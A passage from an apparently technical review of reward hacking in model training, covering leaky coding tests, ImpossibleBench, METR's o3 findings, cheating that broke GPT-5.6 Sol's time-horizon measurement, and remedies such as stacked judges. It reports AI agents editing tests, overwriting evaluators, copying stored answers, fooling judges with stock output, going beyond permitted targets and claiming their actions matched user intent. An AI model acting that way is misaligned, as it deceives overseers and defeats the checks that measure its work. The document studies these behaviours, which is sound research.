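These percentages are shares of tasks, not estimates of f. One bad patch is enough to make a task hackable, even if a policy in training would almost never write that patch.

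### Wrong patches that agents actually submitted

Rajan examined patches that agents had submitted as honest attempts, to find out how often tests reward wrong patches when no one is deliberately searching for them. One source was SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 attempts that its developers used to train a coding agent. They kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward.

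Rajan checked 873 of those patches, none of them identical to the reference fix. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the patches in this second group, and those it judged wrong made up 6.9% of the 873. With a second model's review, the figure is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if either verdict is enough.

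| Patches that passed the tests | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard | 142 | 2.8% |

The first two rows leave out patches identical to the reference fix. Counting those as correct would lower the rates to roughly 6.4% and 4.6%. Rajan mostly picked Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests covered few of the stated requirements, so they are not a random sample. Language models judged the patches in the table without any human labels, though they reviewed only patches that had already behaved differently when run.

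These rates are 1 minus the precision, not f. Suppose 6.9% of passing patches are wrong and the tests accept every correct one. Then f is about 4.4% if 40% of the policy's patches pass, but only about 0.8% if 10% pass.

The standard for counting a passing patch as wrong can change the result far more than the choice of benchmark. On DeepSWE, 542 of the 1,344 passing patches, about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two language models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts by writing extra tests that the reference solution passes. Rajan notes that the two audits used different models, attempts and rules. The similarity between 40% and 43.5% suggests that the rule for confirming an error accounts for much of the gap between the 12 confirmed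 errors and TestJack's 43.5%, but nobody has applied both rules to the same patches.

A deliberate search can also miss errors that occur naturally. Rajan first attacked 112 DeepSWE tasks and found nine hackable. Rajan then examined the leaderboard, leaving out tasks already repaired or excluded, and still found wrong patches that passed on eight others. Policies can therefore earn reward for wrong work on more tasks than a deliberate search finds hackable.

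Higher model scores on the tasks an audit flags are weak evidence that the audit is right. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But it was also 27.1 points higher on the 32 tasks where that attacker had passed the tests at all, whether or not its patch was correct. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from some tasks being easier to pass. When Rajan combined three runs of the attacker, a smaller effect of hackability remained.

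Audits before training don't find every fault. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited the tasks beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during the run. Some problems in the public collection R2E-Gym had empty descriptions, and another public collection, SWE-Gym, exposed the correct fix in the project's version history. These fixes don't give an error rate, but they show that an agent in training can expose faults its developers overlooked.

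### Training with the original tests and with stricter ones

To find out whether a test suite that rewards wrong programs makes a policy worse, Zhang trained the same model with two different sets of tests.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts. All runs used the same 250 MBPP tasks. In the *leaky arm*, a program earned reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the *hardened arm*, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Zhang then scored both arms with the extra tests on 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

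Zhang wrote down the main questions and how to answer them before collecting the relevant data, a practice called preregistration. This prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Zhang calls the results of the preregistered analyses *confirmatory* and those of later analyses *exploratory*.

The main confirmatory question was whether training on the leaky tests would lower accuracy on new tasks by more than 1.5 percentage points. The hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, and the 95% upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, half the limit. The extra tests were used both to reward the hardened arm and to score the results. This should, if anything, have favoured that arm, which makes the small gap more convincing.

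But the policies learned little in either arm. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss from the leaky tests, but when training adds only about 2 points, there is little gain to lose. A loss at the upper bound of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of what the policy would otherwise have gained.

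The leaky arm looked much better on training reward. It earned reward on about 58.8% of its attempts, 8.37 points more than the hardened arm's 50.4%. About 50.0% of the leaky arm's attempts passed both sets of tests, and 8.8% passed only the original ones, so nearly all of the extra reward came from programs that the stricter tests would have rejected. Zhang once describes the 8.8% as a share of the rewarded attempts, but the other figures add up only if it is a share of all attempts. About 15% of the rewarded attempts failed the extra tests.

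### Predicting where the tests will fail

Zhang also audited the tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang recorded the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share, the task's *leakiness*, predicted which tasks would reward failing programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty.

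Two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, went through the same procedure. The first two rows of the table are confirmatory, and the last row is exploratory.

| Result | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and rewarded failures | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rewarded programs failing the extra tests: leaky minus clean tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
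| Share of those failures that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

Part of the correlation is expected, because the audit and the training measure compare the same two sets of tests on the same tasks. It could still have been low if training had changed the kinds of programs the models wrote. The audit is therefore useful for finding weak tests before a run, though it requires 16 attempts per task. If few of those attempts pass, a score of zero is weak evidence that the task's tests are sound.

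Zhang calculated that repairing the tests for the 18 worst of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the rewarded failures. Some of these 18 rank among the worst because their extra tests reject correct programs, so the repair would have to cover both sets of tests. Zhang did not train a model on the repaired tasks.

The correlation shows where failing programs earn reward, but it doesn't show where the policy gets worse. In an exploratory analysis, the leaky arm of the Qwen model did 1.60 points worse than the hardened arm on the 47 new MBPP tasks with leaky tests, and about the same on the other 81. Five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference. By contrast, the leaky arm of the DeepSeek model was 1.39 points ahead, and the Llama result was inconclusive.

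### When the stricter tests are wrong

So far, a program has counted as a spurious success if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen model's leaky arm and could confirm an error in only 1,342 (47.57%). The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs come from a limited number of tasks.

In one task, a program must find the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution has a bug that discards earlier runs, so it returns 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". EvalPlus generated the expected answers by running that solution, and as a result 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. Another task calls for whole numbers, but three of its extra tests use decimals. This defect caused all 97 failures that Zhang examined on that task. Other programs failed because the instructions were ambiguous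 or a correct solution was too slow for very large inputs.

With the extra tests as the standard, f for the original tests in the leaky arm is about 18%. If only the programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong count as spurious, f falls to about 9% and precision rises from 85% to 93%. The 9% figure may be too low, because it treats every unconfirmed program as correct, including the ambiguous ones. Any audit that uses a stricter test as its reference overstates f when that test rejects correct work, because it counts those rejections as spurious successes.

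Zhang found these defects in the extra tests over several rounds, which lowered the confirmed share from 68.84% under the first set of rules to 59.91% and then 47.57%. The rules could only remove programs from the wrong group, so further checking might lower the share again. The Llama figure of 62.8% had the least checking and doesn't show that Llama exploited the tests more than the other models.

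Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.0% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.6% of those by MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the newer models that judged their own programs, failed the extra tests. Both rates are close to the 15% for the small Qwen model in training. Much stronger models should make fewer real mistakes on these short tasks, so the similar rates also suggest that defects in the extra tests account for many of the failures. Nobody has examined those programs by hand to confirm this.

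Some programs that passed the hardened arm's tests should perhaps have failed too. Across all of Zhang's hardened runs, 1.4% of rewarded programs failed the original MBPP tests. For most tasks, the two sets have no test in common, so the larger hardened set is not just the original tests plus new ones. Zhang rescored the DeepSeek and Llama results with both sets together and reached the same overall conclusion about accuracy on new tasks.

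Rajan found the same problem in larger software tasks. When a language model wrote new tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. The reference fix isn't always the better solution either, since 15 of the SWE-smith patches that Rajan's reviewing model labeled harmless followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. Anyone who measures f against a stricter test should therefore read a sample of the disagreements before counting them all as errors by the weaker test.

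### Errors that earned reward without spreading

In the Qwen runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The policies therefore earned spurious rewards from the start and did not learn to earn more of them.

Zhang's exploratory analyses suggest that training selected mistakes the models already made instead of teaching new ones. Zhang identified 11 tasks with a characteristic wrong output and sampled the untrained models on them. On nine of these tasks, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' rewarded failures as among the trained models'. On the task with the most rewarded failures, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on a single program that earned reward.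 Zhang also searched for signs of deliberate cheating and found none.

This happened even though GRPO reinforced some wrong programs. In about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one rewarded attempt, every rewarded program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage in the group went to wrong programs. In theory, training on such groups could have made those mistakes more common.

To check whether growth needed more time, Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which only failing programs earned reward did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, since the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, since the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. Zhang did not run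 the Qwen model for 800 steps.

Zhang relates the absence of growth to the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which wrong outputs don't spread while J is positive. The original tests have a positive J, but that can't fully explain the absence of growth, because the policies of Egashira and colleagues collapsed even though J started positive.

### Why planted errors did more damage

The planted "python" error reduced accuracy almost to zero within 500 steps, so 400 or 800 steps is not obviously too short to show harm. Model size can't explain the difference either, because one of the models that collapsed had 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than Zhang's largest. Size could still matter if larger models are better at finding faults in a test suite, but Zhang's experiment could not test this.

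A more important difference is that writing "python" earned reward on every question, whereas a program that wrongly passes one MBPP task's tests usually has a mistake specific to that task, such as mishandling an empty list. The policy therefore had no single habit to learn, as with Zhu and Kang's wrong labels.

The runs also differed more in the number of attempts than in the number of steps. Zhang's totals imply 16 attempts per step, or two groups of eight, for 6,400 attempts in a 400-step run. The arithmetic experiments used 256 attempts per step and 128,000 in all, 20 times as many. With two tasks per step, each of Zhang's 250 tasks came up about three times in a run. A wrong program specific to one task therefore had about three chances to be reinforced, whereas "python" could be reinforced in every group where only some attempts earned reward.

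Policies can also exploit faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with an ordinary judging model that had a weakness the policy could trigger on any question. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were the same stock phrase. In another experiment with a judging model, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed. With these checkers, as with the planted "python" error, there was a response that earned reward whatever the question. The MBPP tests apparently allowed no such response.

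Leaky tests might also do more harm in a run that repeated the same tasks many times, since a policy could then learn the particular wrong program that passes each task's tests. Even Zhang's 800-step runs used each task only about six times.

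## Reward hacking observed in agents

Some systems have found an unintended way to earn reward and come to rely on it, unlike the policies in Zhang's experiment. The risk is greater for an *agent*, a policy that acts in an environment over many steps, because it may be able to access the test files, the scoring code or a stored answer. In this section, a true path requires both a correct result and a permitted method, so an agent that copies the expected answer has not followed a true path, even though its answer is right.

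### The boat, the hand and the block

In the best-known early case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players without attempting to finish the race.

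*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the points as a *shaping reward*. Unlike a sparse reward, a shaping reward is given for steps toward a goal, to make the goal easier to learn. If the only reward had been for finishing, circling would have earned nothing. But a beginner that never finished would have had no reward to learn from, like the policy that never found a path through the larger star-shaped graphs.

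OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and the system fitted a reward function to their choices. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators approved of this behavior, so it earned reward even though the hand held nothing.

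This reward was not sparse either, since the fitted function could score the agent's behaviour at any moment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. One kind of misjudged clip could therefore distort the reward for much of the rest. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped the evaluators judge depth, which improved the checker and so lowered f.

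The third case comes closer to a sparse reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's underside while the arm wasn't touching it. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its underside without stacking it. This reward measured an outcome instead of progress, though it still increased with height. A pass/fail reward with its threshold at the height of one block would also have rewarded flipping the block.

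In all three cases, an unintended behaviour satisfied the measure every time the agent tried it, so the agent could exploit the error. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a language model passes an ordinary programming test, someone has to read the program to tell whether the pass is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests so that no program can both follow the written specification and pass. The true-path probability p is then 0, so measured success S, which here is the pass rate, equals f.

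In one task, a function must count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. This is a *one-off* alteration, which changes a single expected value. A *conflicting* alteration adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

Each kind had 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair existing software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, where they write short programs. A language model wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original fix or the unchanged project could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

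Agents still passed many of the altered SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On the one-off version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require some understanding of the project.

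The rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks, so a developer looking only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer the stricter version. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording had less effect and lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

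On this benchmark, letting agents end a run by asking for human help had a larger effect. GPT-5's reward hacking rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of what the benchmark measured in the two OpenAI models was therefore how they behaved when the only alternative was to keep failing.

*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods against reward hacking, argues that incorrect tests of this kind may confuse a model about which instruction to follow. The loosest wording in *ImpossibleBench* is open to that objection because it asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. The strictest wording leaves little room for such confusion, but GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under it.

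Setting p to 0 guarantees that every pass is spurious, but some passes may still be honest misunderstandings. Claude Opus 4.1 made one change that contradicted the specification and said it was meant to keep older code working. The researchers could not tell whether the model had misread the task or made up an excuse.

### From impossible tasks to ordinary ones

An f measured on impossible tasks may not hold on ordinary ones. Averaged over the eight models, agents that could see the tests and resubmit passed 83% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 38% of the conflicting ones. If they also cheated successfully on 38% of the original tasks they could not solve properly, then with t = 1, p would be (0.83 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 73%, and one pass in eight would be spurious.

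That figure is probably too high, because ordinary tasks seldom contain an open contradiction, and an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat. But the true figure isn't zero. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passes that a monitoring model had flagged on the original tasks, and most were cheating.

Impossible tasks would also be bad for training. Suppose a program that follows the specification counts as a true path whether or not it passes the tests. Then p is above 0, but the altered tests reject every such program, so t is 0 and J is −f. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, training on these tasks would teach a policy to stop following the specification.

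A developer could include such tasks by accident. The OpenAI audit mentioned earlier found that most of the hard SWE-bench Verified tasks it covered had tests that reject correct solutions. These tests may still accept some correct solutions, but if they reject every correct solution a policy writes, the policy can earn reward only by cheating.

### Rates reported for newer models

AI companies now publish results on their own impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates for that model and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026.

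| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row, but without a prompt against hacking it still hacked on more than a third of the coding problems. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per cell. If so, the models differ by only three attempts in the first row. The prompt against hacking seems to have backfired for Opus 4.6 on the graphical tasks, where it hacked more often with the prompt than without it. These rates can't be compared with those in *ImpossibleBench* because the tasks and prompts differ.

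Such figures can also contain mistakes. Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 after publication.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a larger improvement. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In response, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This rate counts overstepping whether or not the model gains anything by it, so it is not a measure of f.

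A result of 0% also has a margin of error. Zero cases in 100 attempts, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Outside researchers have also compared companies' models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models on coding and other tasks. All the models exploited flaws in the task specification, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly hacked the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 frontier models on script-graded tool-use tasks. The tasks and definitions vary too much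 across these results to give a typical rate.

### METR's account of o3

Agents also cheat on tasks that were not designed to be impossible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to make its tasks robust to cheating and tested them on people and language-model agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) nonetheless describes agents that changed the scoring code or found a stored answer instead of doing the work. It focuses on OpenAI's o3, but METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

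An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of METR's tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR's main explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

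These rates count attempted hacks, many of which failed, so they can't be substituted for f. In one task, the agent often searched for stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted these searches as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, though they could not have earned any reward.

METR thought it might have missed a good deal of hacking. To check its methods, it searched one set of runs by an older Claude model both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Inspecting scores found three hacks and reading transcripts found four, including two of the same ones, for a total of five. If the methods' misses were independent, the standard estimate from two overlapping searches would be 3 × 4/2 = 6 hacks, so both methods missed about one. With counts this small, the estimate is very rough, and it is too low if some hacks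 are hard for both methods to find.

o3 answered no in all ten trials when asked afterwards whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions had matched the user's intentions.

METR also added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs (a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%). By contrast, stricter wording greatly reduced o3's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, possibly because it gave the model the alternative of stopping and explaining the flaw, while METR's instructions only ruled out the hack. The tasks were also very different, so this explanation is uncertain.

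METR paid people who attempted its tasks more for better scores, so they had a reason to cheat too. METR knows of only one case where a person cheated the way the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Three ways to score a cheating run

METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but cheating was too common for the measurement to be usable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

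The horizon depends on how METR scores the cheating runs. Suppose that out of 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, 30 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 40 cheat. Let h be the share that cheat. If every cheating run would otherwise pass, h is the spurious-success term, (1 − p)f. The table gives the success rate in this invented example under three scoring rules, along with METR's actual results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

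| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | p | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | p/(1 − h) | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | p + h | 70% | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, removes the spurious-success term. Counting it as success keeps the whole term, as would any benchmark that doesn't check for cheating. Discarding the cheating runs also removes them from the total, so the result always lies between the other two. In the example, the model's success rate is below 50% if cheating counts as failure, exactly 50% if the runs are discarded and above 50% if cheating counts as success. The same 100 runs would therefore put the time horizon below, at or above this task length, depending on the rule.

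Counting cheating runs as failures correctly measures how often the agent succeeded honestly, provided that METR detects all the cheating. It gives only a lower limit on how often the agent could have succeeded honestly, since some of the runs that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Counting those runs as successes gives the upper limit, because it assumes that all of them would have. Discarding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest runs on the same tasks, which is an overestimate if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck.

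Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Although this interval overlaps with the one for the first rule, the sixfold difference between the two estimates is due to the scoring, because both come from the same runs.

The first two estimates also depend on how much cheating METR detects. Zhong and colleagues found that language models reading transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If METR caught 65% of the cheating in the example, 14 of the 40 cheating runs would still count as successes. The success rate would then be 44% instead of 30% under the first rule, and 59% instead of 50% under the second, which discards the runs METR caught. The third rule would give 70% no matter how much cheating METR caught.

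METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considers values as high as 270 hours well beyond what its tasks can measure. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

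### Whether reward is the cause

The models in these evaluations received no reward for their scores, as METR notes in its 2025 account. METR takes their cheating as evidence of a habit they learned in training, on tasks that presumably resembled METR's. This inference is reasonable, but an evaluation alone can't confirm it, because a model might have picked up the habit another way.

Models may instead learn to hack rewards from documents they are trained on. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to hack rewards but never demonstrated it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the result holds up, a model could start to hack without ever having been rewarded for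 it.

Comparing models with and without a given kind of training gives better evidence of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* made this comparison and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploit specifications. This supports METR's inference but doesn't show which rewards were responsible.

Experiments in which researchers can watch the training give clearer evidence of reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite one where the policy could overwrite the program that tested it. Hacking became established in two of eight runs that used only reinforcement learning, and in two of six where the policy had first been primed with other training. At the peak, the policy hacked in 80% to 90% of attempts. In another experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving only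 1.2% of problems.

These results show that reward can make a hack a policy's main behaviour. They also suggest why nobody can infer how a finished model was trained from the model alone. Two hacking runs out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 65%, and even runs with the same set-up had different outcomes. A company's private training run has its own tasks, checkers and safeguards, so its rate of hacking could differ greatly from the rate in any published experiment or evaluation.

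Learning to reward hack may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained Hacker-Opus, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, to seek reward by hacking. The model they started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. They therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents in which AI agents carried out such attacks.

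Comparing a model before and after training can link such a change to the training as a whole. Linking it to the hacking requires a second model, trained for equally long on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Even then, the result would apply to Hacker-Opus, but the models in the actual incidents may have learned their behaviour differently. Qi and colleagues also warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning, and they expect eliminating it to become harder as models grow more capable.

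## Trials of remedies

Precision depends only on p, t and f, so a developer can try to improve it by lowering f or by raising t or p. A developer can also try to correct the training update for the errors that remain. In this section, a path counts as true if its answer is correct, except in one experiment on logical rules, where the rule must also work when the objects are renamed.

### Stacking checks

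Rewarding an attempt only if it passes several checks can lower f. Suppose each of three checks accepts 20% of wrong attempts. If their errors are independent, f falls to 0.2³ = 0.008. If all three accept the same wrong attempts, f stays at 0.2. For a policy with p = 0.1 and checks that accept every correct attempt, precision is 93% in the first case and 36% in the second.

Partial overlap is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose a tenth of wrong attempts always pass all three checks, and each check independently accepts a ninth of the rest. Each check still has an f of 0.2, but the stack has an f of about 0.101, and adding similar checks could not bring it below 0.1. Stacking can also reduce t. Three independent checks that each accept 90% of correct attempts together accept only 73%.

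*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much errors overlapped in a panel of nine language-model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the panel carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If two checks each accepted wrong outputs at a rate of f = 0.2, and their false acceptances were this correlated, both would accept a wrong output at a rate of 0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.10, compared with 0.04 if the checks were independent.

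Varying the judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate their shared errors. Both papers studied judges used for evaluation, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains against a panel of judges.

### Re-testing under new names

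A second check is more useful if it tests something the first one doesn't. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tried this on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

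The stricter checker gives every train and car a new name, leaves features such as colour unchanged, and retests the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models from 2025 on the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Passed the ordinary check | Also passed after renaming | Precision of the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
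| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% | 4% |

The ordinary check ranks the models in the reverse of their true order. For GPT-5 nano, f was about 76%.

Helff and colleagues attribute these lists to reinforcement learning, because the models trained without it produced none. However, two of the three OLMo models trained with it also produced none, and OpenAI's training methods are only presumed. The researchers got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each, one with the ordinary checker and one with the stricter checker. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards from the two checks diverged around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. If each attempt earned either 0 or 10, the spurious-success term was about 0.35. In the copy trained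 with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

This trial succeeded against an exploitable error, but it covered only one type of puzzle and one run per checker. The gap can reveal only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by all its features could pass the renamed puzzle and still fail on new trains. Renaming the nations in the medal table would not expose the program that uses the gold count, but changing the medal counts could. Renaming also would not correct a wrong direction in the answer key, because the renamed puzzle would contain the same mistake.

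### Retraining the judge or penalizing the policy

Repairing test suites and alternating with a perfect checker, both discussed earlier, also lower f. If the checker is a judging model, a developer can instead train it to reject known tricks. Gupta and Joshi summarize work by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for strings that made a judge accept wrong answers and then retrained the judge on them. False acceptances fell from an average of 655 to 42 over ten training runs, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. But a new search found strings that still made it accept wrong answers between 9% and 31% of the time.

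A developer can also lower f without changing the checker, because f depends on which wrong outputs the policy produces. In the Phi-4-mini experiment, Wu and Tang also reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activations resembled those of a shortcut. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised true success from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method needs access to the model's activations, and the trial covered only one exploit, in which the policy overwrote its evaluator.

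### Adding a judge to a rule

Two checks can also be combined in the opposite way, so that an attempt passes if either check accepts it. This can raise t but can't lower f, since every wrong answer that passed the first check still passes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested a combination of this kind, where a fixed rule checks every answer and a language model reviews only those the rule rejects.

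On answers to DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to the rule raised t from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone and 57.3 after training with the rule and judge together. The judge added 25.7% to the training time.

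Fine-tuning the judge on labelled verdicts improved it but made the training result worse. The share of wrongly rejected answers that it recovered rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. When the researchers used this judge in training, the reward it gave surged after about 450 steps, but the reward from a reference model, GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark score was 55.6, and training eventually collapsed.

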